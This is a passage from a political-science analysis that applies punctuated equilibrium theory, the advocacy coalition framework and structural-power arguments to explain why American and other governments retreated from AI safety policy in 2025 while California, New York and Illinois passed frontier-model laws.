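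Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, and no established group of specialists controlled the issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state politics between 2019 and 2022, just before the AI boom. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states and examined how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that AI had no policy subsystem of its own, meaning no set of people and organisations who regularly tried to shape policy on it. Legislators also had no settled definition of the problem and few party cues to follow.

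This gave advocates unusual freedom to choose the policy field to which an issue would belong, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". They add it to Baumgartner and Jones's idea of venue shopping, in which advocates look for a friendlier institution. A bill about an algorithm can be treated as a matter of insurance, transport or criminal justice, and some of these fields divide the parties more than others. Cooperation between the parties was common at first but became harder as AI was linked to issues that one party already regarded as its own. Only about 2% of the offices that the researchers emailed answered the survey, though the case studies support its finding that the field was unsettled.

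Between 2016 and 2020, federal strategy documents already treated AI mainly as an economic and geopolitical matter. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Schiff analysed 63 such documents that the federal government published or collected in those years. The problems and solutions in them were mostly about matters such as research funding, a larger skilled workforce, access to data and military competition. The documents mentioned ethics surprisingly often, but they seldom turned it into specific measures, and they often recommended trustworthy AI as a way to get more people to use the technology.

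On this view, the years of safety policy were an interruption, and in 2025 Trump returned to the thinking that had guided federal policy under Obama and in his own first term. That would make 2023 a better candidate than 2025 for a punctuation, although the change did not last. The return to earlier thinking also explains why the image of a race was available so quickly. The comparison is limited because strategy documents are a poor guide to what agencies do, and most of these were written before any debate about testing frontier models. Trump's return was also incomplete, since he kept a federal testing office that had not existed in 2020.

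The AI Safety Institute's survival under another name fits the theory better than the revocation does, because Baumgartner and Jones expect organisations created in a burst of attention to outlast that attention. The reporting duty rested on an order and an unfinished rule, so no organisation had a stake in defending it.

Trump's quick revocation of the order is weak evidence for the theory. It says that sudden breaks happen when friction holds policy in place while pressure builds, but any president who disliked the order could have revoked it on his first day, whether or not pressure had built up. A sudden break in Congress or the European Union would have been much stronger evidence, but policy moved little there. Friction explains the contrast with Trump's orders, but so does the fact that passing a law requires many more people to agree than issuing an executive order does.

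The American retreat was also unusual because it was an abrupt withdrawal and began on a president's first day. The 2009 study found that governments take up new issues more abruptly than they drop old ones. It also cites work by Peter John and Will Jennings on the speeches in which British monarchs read out the government's plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities in those speeches came in a new government's first year. Cairney likewise argues that radical shifts with a new president are unlikely, because specialists carry on with most policy whoever wins. One explanation for the American retreat is that AI safety had too few established specialists to continue the work.

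### Did the alarm simply wear off?

The economist Anthony Downs offered a less dramatic account of how public concern rises and falls. In a 1972 article about the environment he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages, which Cairney summarises:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public has not noticed.
2. The public discovers it with alarm and hopes for a quick solution.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost or how far they would have to change their behaviour.
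4. Interest gradually declines, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though it may be no smaller than before.

The AI summits seem to follow Downs's issue-attention cycle closely. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for years before 2022, political leaders became alarmed in 2023, and by the Paris summit in February 2025 many of them were talking about the cost of regulation. Downs also expected some organisations to survive the loss of interest, as the testing institutes did.

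But people did not lose interest in AI, as the size of the Paris summit and the number of American AI bills in 2025 showed. Politicians were paying more attention to AI, and many had come to see it differently. Downs has little to say about such changes in an issue's image, which are central to Baumgartner and Jones's theory. Downs's cycle also implies a slow decline, whereas the American retreat has an exact starting date.

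The public doesn't seem to have stopped worrying either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in the United States and elsewhere in which most people were consistently more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. If that worry persisted while federal policy retreated, the important question is how far politicians follow public opinion on AI.

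The best evidence is from before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag for AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted them by whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether a rise in one group's messages accompanied a rise in the other's. When public messages increased by one standard deviation (a typical weekly fluctuation), members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages that week, or 22% above their average. For messages about innovation, the increase was 20%.

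Schiff found no statistically significant effect for ethics or competition. The estimate for ethics was an increase of 13%, but with only 413 congressional messages on ethics, a modest effect would have been hard to detect. People who use the AI hashtag are hardly representative of the public, and another factor, such as a news event, may have influenced both groups. Still, his results give little reason to think that public worry about AI's harms would have restrained Congress or the White House in 2025.

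Stories may matter more than the number of messages. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They sent some offices a story, others expert information and the rest only background on the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged legislators as effectively as expert information did. That supports the idea that images matter, at least in getting legislators interested.

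### Did AI safety move to the states?

Baumgartner and Jones think the many venues in American government make large changes difficult but also give people who lose in one place somewhere else to go. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* mentions the states as places to act on problems that have not reached the national agenda. If the theory is right, AI safety advocates who lost their influence in Washington should have turned to the states and won there.

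Three large states did pass laws on frontier models. Governor Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

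Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, it also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

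Illinois went further. Its legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as largely modelled on those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists what the law adds, mainly a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028 and an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers.

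Pritzker gave the reason the theory would predict. He said Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had "so far been unwilling", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, describes the result as "essentially a national framework". That is plausible for the duty to publish, because anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California.

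The timing fits the theory less well. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, so the federal retreat cannot explain why legislators first took up frontier models. It may explain why later bills such as SB 53 succeeded, but SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, and Newsom might have signed it under any president.

The states are not a uniformly friendly venue for AI safety policy either. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees called for responsible AI but gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who analysed 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, says in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that politicians mostly treat AI as an ordinary policy problem. States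 were less likely to adopt AI laws when inflation or unemployment rose, and more likely to adopt them under full Democratic control.

Parinandi found no sign that states copied one another in those years. By 2026 Illinois was openly building on the laws of California and New York, which suggests a small version of the positive feedback that the theory predicts. But this pattern rests on only three laws in under a year, and Democrats governed all three states.

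Colorado also had a Democratic governor, but its legislature cut back its AI law. The original, passed in 2024, was the country's first broad AI law and covered the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls "reservations". Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, and the state postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops many procedural duties, including the requirement to assess a system's impact.

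Opponents of the Colorado law had been changing venues too. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes a challenge in federal court, after which the state's attorney general said that he would not enforce the old law while the new one was pending. Goodwin connects the state's change of mind with Trump's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds a local concern, that technology companies would avoid doing business in the state. (Whether such fears give companies power over governments is a question for theories of structural power.)

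The states took over only part of the safety policy that Washington had abandoned. They strengthened rules on catastrophic risks from the largest models, while the best-known state law against unfair automated decisions became weaker. The EU and Britain made much the same distinction. The venue claim therefore holds for catastrophic-risk rules in three states, but it does not explain why protections against unfair automated decisions were weakened in Colorado as well as in Washington and Europe. And the states can serve as an alternative only as long as Congress does not override them.

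### What the theory can and cannot predict

Critics can object that punctuated equilibrium theory doesn't predict when policy will change or in which direction. Stable policy counts as equilibrium and sharp change counts as punctuation, so the theory fits both outcomes but explains neither unless it can predict which to expect.

Defenders of punctuated equilibrium theory accept part of this criticism. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* concedes that it is "extremely difficult (and perhaps impossible)" to specify all the causes behind every change in a national budget. But they argue that the theory can predict the distribution of changes, with many tiny ones, few moderate ones and some enormous ones. Older models of budgeting predicted a bell curve, which does not fit the data. Seismologists likewise cannot give the date of the next great earthquake, but they know roughly how the sizes of earthquakes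 are distributed.

This reply works well where there are thousands of observations, but AI safety policy has supplied only a handful, so nobody can calculate a meaningful kurtosis for it. Even a fat-tailed distribution would not prove that friction caused it. The 2009 study found that news coverage also changes in jumps, although editors can switch subjects easily, and suggested that imitation and fashion might produce the same pattern. Imitation is a serious possibility here, since Britain renamed its institute just after the Paris summit and Colorado's legislators could look to Washington and Brussels as examples.

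Baumgartner argues that large change becomes likely when the existing policy is so discredited that its defenders give up. He sees this as close to Hall's account of how governing ideas collapse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hardly anyone defended the private companies that had screened American airline passengers, and a Republican administration created a large new federal agency to do the job. Nothing comparable had happened to AI safety policy by January 2025. The reporting rule had not had time to fail, and many people still defended Biden's approach, though they had lost control of the White House. By this standard, the retreat looks more like an easy reversal than the collapse of an established policy.

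### How the retreat could end

On this theory, federal safety policy would return in a burst. An alarming event, or an accumulation of smaller ones, would have to draw attention back to the dangers, and politicians who had seen AI mainly as a race would have to see it as a hazard again. The alarm over the hacking abilities of new models in 2026 is an obvious candidate. Trump himself could make the change, since the low friction that let him revoke Biden's order would also let him issue his own. But an alarming event could also strengthen the view of AI as a race, if officials concluded that the country needed the dangerous model before its rivals had it.

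How long the new policy lasted would depend on what governments created while attention was high. An executive order would be as easy to revoke as Biden's was, whereas institutional friction would make a statute or a well-funded agency harder to undo. The three state laws could make a federal statute more likely, because companies already comply with much of what it would contain.

The theory would be weakened if federal safety policy returned in moderate steps, year by year, as evidence of risk accumulated, without any jump in attention or change in AI's image. The theory predicts that governments rarely change policy this way. It would also be weakened if attention jumped, officials again described AI as a danger, and several institutions took up the issue, but policy stayed the same even where one signature could change it. Something other than attention and friction would then have to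 explain why the retreat continued.

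## Did one coalition of advocates defeat another?

Rising attention to AI did not by itself reduce safety policy. Advocates also had to persuade officials that regulation was the greater danger. The advocacy coalition framework, which the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, describes policymaking as a long contest between alliances with different beliefs. A government programme reflects the beliefs of whichever alliance was winning when officials wrote it. On this account, supporters of AI safety policy lost the executive branch in January 2025 to a rival alliance that had already decided what policies it wanted.

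### Beliefs, allies and resources

The framework analyzes one policy subsystem at a time. Earlier American research on subsystems had concentrated on congressional committees, agencies and interest groups. Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework* explains that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith counted anyone who tries to influence the issue, including scientists, consultants and journalists.

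Nobody can weigh all the evidence on a complicated issue, so people filter it through their existing beliefs. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted these beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far government should interfere in markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one issue, including how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should act. Secondary beliefs concern the details. In AI policy, the conviction that companies cannot be trusted to judge the dangers of their own models is a policy core belief, while a preference for a threshold of 10^26 operations is a secondary one. People give up secondary beliefs much more readily than core beliefs.

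An advocacy coalition is a group whose members share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. They may plan a campaign together or just exchange information and adjust to one another. Researchers have found between one and five coalitions in most of the subsystems they have examined. Sometimes one coalition dominates for a long time because its opponents are disorganised.

Coalitions draw on six kinds of resources: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. Legal authority matters most, and a coalition that dominates a subsystem has it almost by definition.

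People also remember losses better than gains, which leads them to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith called this the "devil shift". It helps hold a coalition together, because members who overestimate their opponents also overestimate the danger of doing nothing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have shown the devil shift when he renamed the AI Safety Institute and complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. The institute had no power to regulate or censor anybody, but he may have been exaggerating for effect, and his press statement is not enough to establish what he believed.

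### When a coalition loses its programme

In the framework, a major change alters the policy core of a programme, meaning its basic direction, while a minor change alters secondary aspects. Trump's declared goal of American dominance in AI was a major change by this definition, and the renaming of Britain's institute was a minor one. There are four routes to major change:

1. An external shock is an event outside the issue or the territory, such as a recession or a change of governing party, that shifts resources from one coalition to another.
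2. An internal shock happens within the subsystem, as when a nuclear accident hits nuclear policy. People are quicker to blame the coalition in charge after an internal shock than after an external one.
3. Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in people's beliefs or intentions as a result of experience, including new research.
4. A negotiated agreement is a settlement between rival coalitions. It is most likely in a "hurting stalemate", when both sides find the present policy unacceptable and neither can get what it wants from another institution.

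None of these is sufficient by itself, because a coalition also has to take advantage of the opening. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that theory explains little about how coalitions do this.

Sabatier also claimed that the core of a programme will not change much while the coalition that created it remains in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023), B. T. Heinmiller's summary of his own research, makes "in power" more precise by borrowing the idea of a veto player, a person or body whose consent a change requires. Defenders of a policy can block major change as long as they control at least one veto player. Once they have lost them all, major change is possible but not certain.

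Heinmiller's version explains well why Biden's order was so vulnerable. The president is the only veto player for an executive order, so the order's defenders lost their power to block its repeal in one election. They could have protected a statute with just 41 senators, enough to prevent a final vote on most bills.

### What reviews of the framework found

Researchers have applied the framework hundreds of times. Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009), in *Themes and Variations*, reviewed 80 applications from nearly twenty years and found that the evidence tended to support the framework's hypotheses. Sabatier was not a neutral judge of his own framework, but the review acknowledged that it was still unclear how external events lead to policy change, why members leave coalitions and when rival coalitions learn from each other.

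*There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued another 161 applications of the framework published between 2007 and 2014. *Policy Change* (2017) examines 148 policy processes described in 67 articles from the same years. Researchers often attributed the same change to several routes, and they ignored many of the framework's other concepts. If an election, a scandal and a change of mind can all explain one decision, it is hard to tell which mattered.

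Most of these studies also began with a single policy change and then looked for a route that fitted. In *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues ran a harder test by tracing the causes of 76 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy from 2007 to 2021. They found the four routes, but also attempts to calm a conflict, constraints left by earlier decisions, and technical learning among specialists. They regard the routes as incomplete rather than wrong.

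Dowding's *The advocacy coalition framework*, a chapter with the same title as Weible and Nohrstedt's, is much harsher. He considers the framework largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses close to trivial, with little evidence even for those. The claim about staying in power is open to the charge of triviality, since hardly anyone would expect a coalition to let its opponents rewrite its programme while it had the votes to stop them. The claim is more demanding where a policy's founders stayed in office, because there it predicts that the policy's core will survive.

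### Two coalitions or three?

In a conference paper, Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the framework to American AI policy under Biden. They identified two coalitions and compared their beliefs, resources and strategies, taking some categories from the framework and others from the material itself. The "innovation regulationists", despite the name, want as little regulation as possible and lean libertarian, while the "ethical regulationists" want stricter controls. The paper concludes that the innovation side kept American regulation limited during Biden's term.

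If they are right, the safety coalition was not dominant before the retreat. The side that wanted light regulation had already kept binding rules out of federal law, and the election gave it control of the executive branch as well. This would help explain why Biden's officials relied so much on voluntary commitments and an executive order. However, Congress passes few major laws on any subject, so the lack of an AI statute is weak evidence of that side's influence.

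Dividing advocates into two coalitions also leaves open where people worried about catastrophic risk belong. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* treats them as a separate movement. It grew partly out of effective altruism, a community that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and it tried to persuade leaders rather than the general public. This worked in 2023, because politicians knew they did not understand AI, and the experts who explained it to them also warned them about it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, met such experts repeatedly.

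This movement can reasonably be called a coalition of its own. Its policy core belief is that the most capable future models could cause a catastrophe, whereas civil-rights and consumer groups worry mainly about how employers, insurers and the police already use AI. In 2025, officials in London and Washington abandoned work on bias but continued testing models for weapons and hacking risks, which would be odd if a single coalition had backed both agendas.

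But the two groups supported some of the same tools, such as outside testing, and Biden's order served them both. They seem best described as separate coalitions that formed a loose alliance while Biden was president. The list of members below is provisional because coalition members must coordinate as well as share beliefs, and public statements are much better evidence of shared beliefs than of coordination.

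| Coalition | Members | Policy core belief | Resources in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios; many AI companies and investors; free-market think tanks | Regulation threatens American leadership more than AI threatens the public | The presidency, money |
| Ethics and rights | Civil-rights, privacy and consumer groups; many academics | AI already treats people unfairly, and government must stop it | Research, allies in Democratic-led states |
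| Catastrophic risk | AI safety researchers and their funders; groups such as the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047 | The most capable models could cause mass harm, so outsiders must test them | Expertise, personal contacts |

In Leicht's analysis, the catastrophic-risk coalition had little besides expertise. Most people tell pollsters that they support safety rules, but few name AI safety among the issues that matter most to them, so it wins politicians no votes. No party had adopted the cause. Leicht notes that Republicans saw AI safety policy as Biden's, yet Democrats barely objected when Vance disowned AI safety in Paris. The policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not enough to return automatically with the next Democratic victory.

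Both parties can quietly pass some policies without a fight, but only if those policies carry little political risk. Leicht thinks safety rules had become politically risky because opponents could present them as a gift to China or as bureaucracy. He wants safety policy to succeed, and his opinion piece offers no systematic evidence. His account does fit the speed of the collapse, because the coalition had depended on a friendly president's legal authority and had nothing to replace it with.

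### How AI became a party issue

A coalition that becomes attached to one party shares that party's defeats. Jacobson and colleagues examined how such an attachment begins, using their survey and case studies of state legislatures. They looked for four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue joins.

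The survey shows considerable agreement about the problem. Jacobson and colleagues found that 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI. Formal regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. In policing, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so small gaps mean little, but both of these gaps are around 30 percentage points.

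The laws followed a similar pattern. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias, so the Republican sponsor began to argue for transparency instead. Legislators dropped the requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. A trade association of bail insurers helped draft the bill because software that let more people out without bail would hurt their business.

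The same year, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups had testified for it, and ten insurance associations had opposed it or asked for major exemptions. The following year, some Republicans supported a much stricter bill on facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics testified for that bill, and only two witnesses spoke against it.

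Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept light rules because such rules implicitly approved the use of AI, and Democrats could accept them as a first step towards stronger ones. As proposals became more specific and companies' lobbying became more organised, the two parties wanted different things. The study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out conflicts that killed a bill.

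These survey results help explain what Trump chose to remove in 2025. State legislators were already divided over racial bias and compulsory reporting by 2021, and he attacked policies on both. Testing models for help with weapons or hacking was not tied to an old dispute between the parties, and it survived. The survey did not ask about such testing, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the uneven pattern better than a general hostility to anything Biden had done.

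### Which route did the retreat take?

The obvious candidate to explain the retreat is an external shock, the 2024 election. It was mostly about other subjects, but it transferred the presidency from one coalition's allies to another's. The Republican Party's platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect this, since in their framework an election changes who holds power while beliefs stay much the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, too late to have caused the revocation, though it gave people who saw AI as a race a new argument.

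There was no internal shock, since no accident or scandal had discredited the testing institute or the reporting duty.

Trump revoked Biden's order three days before he told his advisers to review what agencies had done under it. If officials had learned from experience, the review would have come first. The people who had written the policy left office without changing their minds, and people with other beliefs replaced them.

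OpenAI's Sam Altman urged senators to regulate AI in 2023 but had changed his public position by 2025. He might have learned something in between. But his change fits another of the framework's hypotheses at least as well, which is that leaders of groups with a material interest, such as companies, can change their positions more easily than leaders of groups that exist to promote a cause.

Rival coalitions are most likely to learn from each other when their conflict is moderate, good data exist and both sides take part in a respected professional forum. Washington lacked all three conditions in 2025, but California came closer to meeting them. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and the state's later, lighter law drew on their report. Supporters of the earlier bill gave up secondary demands, such as compulsory outside audits, but kept their core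 demand that developers of the largest models answer to the public.

In January 2025 the winning side did not need to negotiate an agreement, because it could act without the losers' consent. That was not true in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed the amendment. The 99 votes came from several groups with different beliefs that disliked the same proposal, not from a single safety coalition.

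The framework therefore explains the retreat in Washington much as a change of president does, but it also explains why this president wanted it. People with firm beliefs about AI regulation had joined his side before he won.

The claim that a programme's core survives while its founders hold power has mixed support elsewhere. It fits the EU best, where the same Commission president proposed both the AI Act and its amendments, and the core of the law survived.

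Colorado is a harder case for the claim because Democrats governed the state both when it passed its broad AI law and when it replaced it. Governor Polis had signed the original with reservations, so one can argue that the law's supporters never controlled him and that the claim still holds. But that makes it too easy to decide afterward who was really in power. Heinmiller's version is fairer because it can be tested before the vote, by asking which governor or chamber would block a change. In Colorado, evidently neither the governor nor either chamber would.

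In Britain, the Conservatives who founded the institute had lost office before it was renamed, so the claim allows for that change. It does not explain why Labour postponed the law it had promised. Sabatier made an exception for change imposed by a higher jurisdiction, but Washington has no such authority over London. It can have that authority over American states, and federal preemption is exactly the kind of case he had in mind. If Congress overrode the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, those laws would lose their force even though their supporters still governed those states.

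### Is AI policy too young for this framework?

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith recommended studying a policy subsystem for ten years or more, so that researchers could see whether coalitions last and policies work. Federal policy on frontier models was less than two years old when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Applying their framework here may mean sorting people into coalitions that had hardly formed.

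Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, offer a way to answer the objection. They identify a nascent subsystem, one that is just forming, by three signs: the issue is new or people have begun to see it in a new way, there is little or no policy yet, and it is unclear which level of government should deal with it. A subsystem can be more or less mature, and its age matters less than these signs. American AI policy in 2025 had all three to some degree, and the dispute over state laws was about which level of government should decide.

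They then tested how organisations behave at this stage, using surveys on three new issues in Switzerland: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They asked each organisation which principles it considered most important, which policy tools it supported and which other organisations it worked with. They used a statistical method to sort the organisations into two groups by principles and, separately, two groups by preferred tools.

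Grouping organisations by policy position and by general principles gave different results. On fracking, four of the 22 organisations opposed a ban, but their general principles put them in the same group as twelve that favoured restrictions. Organisations also often worked with the other side. On antibiotics, five farming, meat, pharmacy and veterinary bodies opposed market-based measures. They reported working links with the larger group on the other side in 24% of possible cases, while members of the larger group reported links with one another in only 16%.

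The samples are small, Swiss politics puts unusual weight on consensus, and the researchers did not survey a mature subsystem for comparison. But the pattern resembles the American alliance of 2023, in which people with different reasons for worrying about AI supported the same policy tools. Other researchers have called such groups "coalitions of convenience". They can produce policy quickly, but their members have less reason to defend it on one another's behalf.

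Ingold, Fischer and Cairney's *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems* compared fracking policy in Britain and two Swiss cantons to find out what brings organisations together on a new issue. It tested whether organisations agreed with those that shared their ideology, with recognised leaders, or with those they already knew. Earlier contact mattered far more than ideology or leadership.

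The safety movement's lack of a mature coalition may explain more about the retreat than the contest of beliefs does. According to Leicht, the movement's victories in 2023 depended on access to a few leaders. That access disappears when those leaders leave office, whereas a mature coalition would still have had committee staff, agency officials and local branches working on the issue. If so, the framework fairly describes what AI policy may become, but explains less reliably why it changed in 2025.

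### New allies on the right

A new split opened among conservatives in 2026. On 20 March the White House sent Congress an outline for a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws and regulate lightly. Three days later the Alliance for a Better Future began campaigning for stronger rules. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, its members include the Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the American Principles Project. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on federal and state lobbying and advertising. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and the end of state protections.

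Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, describes two camps competing to write the law. She reports for the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that Heritage founded, and presents both camps' views. Kelly's side had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill by early April and was looking to Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley for bills on age checks and children's safety online. Its opponents, whom she calls accelerationists, included Build American AI, which is the advocacy arm of a $100 million political fund, and a new group that Sacks supports.

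Members of both camps vote for the same party and probably share many deep core beliefs, but they disagree about whether AI companies endanger families or offer hope for the country, which is a policy core belief. This split is hard to explain if coalitions are the same as parties, but Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would look for it as a subsystem matures.

Social media lawsuits helped Kelly's side. In the same week as the launch, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harming young people's mental health, and Kelly expected the verdicts to encourage bereaved parents to campaign. She also cited a poll in which more than 80% of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI. Leicht's warning applies here too, because people who support a rule may not care enough to base their vote on it. But parents are likely to care more about dangers to their children than about a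 hypothetical catastrophe.

This new coalition and the catastrophic-risk movement have a common opponent but different beliefs. The coalition wants age checks, parental controls and limits on chatbots for children, none of which would test whether a model can help build a weapon. The two could easily split. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Mitchell that only child protections would win the family groups' support for overriding state laws. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project seemed willing to bargain. Such a deal could give conservatives much of what they wanted while overriding the state laws on frontier models.

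But the bargain is less tempting than Leamer suggested. A negotiated agreement is most likely when neither side has another way to get what it wants. The accelerationists need Congress, since only a federal law can reliably override the states, but the family groups can keep winning in state legislatures and would lose that option if they accepted the bargain.

### How the losing side could return

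Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay fairly stable for a decade or so. Defeat takes away a coalition's offices and influence, but its members seldom conclude they were wrong. Leicht reports growing support for presenting AI safety as AI "security" to win over Republicans, and he warns the AI safety movement against doing this while keeping its old agenda. The framework predicts that temptation, since people give up secondary matters to protect their core beliefs.

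On this account, the movement would regain influence through a shock, such as a serious accident or an election, and with allies who could supply what it lacks. Leicht doubts both parts of this plan. Nuclear power lost political support after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but AI might cause no serious harm until it causes a catastrophe, after which ordinary politics may no longer function. He also warns the movement against quick alliances with groups that fear for jobs or object to data centres, because it would inherit their unpopular demands. That advice protects the movement's reputation but leaves it small. A coalition with expertise and few supporters needs allies more than one with a party behind it, and the family groups at least have access to Republicans.

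Some of the losing coalition's policies can return even if it does not regain dominance, because the dominant coalition can also learn. Officials who regard AI as a race may still decide to test models that could break into their own networks. They would probably bring back testing without changing their goal, so safety advocates would get the tests but not the wider purpose they had attached to them.

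Whether the next policy is a statute or an executive order matters as much as its timing. Congressional elections such as the November 2026 midterms can give a coalition enough seats to block new statutes, but they cannot bring back a revoked executive order. A friendly president could restore what safety advocates lost as quickly as they lost it, unless their opponents had passed a statute in the meantime. Once a preemption law was in force, 41 senators could block its repeal under a president of either party.

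## Did governments retreat because they depend on AI investment?

Opponents of AI regulation worked hard to win over the Trump administration, but some political scientists think business can influence a government without trying. A government needs a growing economy, and private firms make most of the investment that produces growth. Officials who know this avoid policies that might discourage investment, even if no company has asked them to. Political scientists call this influence structural power. It could explain why governments of different parties in Washington, London, Paris and Brussels became warier of AI rules at about the same time, since all of them wanted AI companies to build and hire on their territory.

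### The market as a prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known version of this argument in a 1982 article, which *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises. A government can't force companies to invest or hire, so it has to offer them incentives. If a reform makes investment less profitable, firms invest less and unemployment rises. Nobody has to organise this punishment, because each firm is only looking after its own profits. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters would like but no party would do, for fear of mass unemployment and companies moving abroad.

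*The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1977 essay by the sociologist Fred Block that Jacobin reprinted, describes the mechanism in more detail. Block argued that a slump reduces tax revenue, makes it harder for governments to borrow and turns voters against officials. Because companies decide how much to invest, they have a veto over policy even without coordinating. Their investment depends on what Block calls business confidence, the sum of every firm's judgment about whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether officials will interfere. He thought lobbying and donations mattered much less, calling them "icing on the cake".

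Block did not think the veto always worked. In a major war the government keeps factories busy, and in a deep depression firms have already stopped investing, so they have little left to threaten. Governments have used such periods to take on new powers. Afterwards firms press officials to undo the changes, and officials drop some reforms but keep those most useful to the economy. The retreat of 2025 looks a little like this, since Trump abolished the reporting duty but kept a testing office that also served as the industry's contact in government. But there was no depression or major mobilisation in 2023, so Block's account doesn't explain why governments adopted safety policy.

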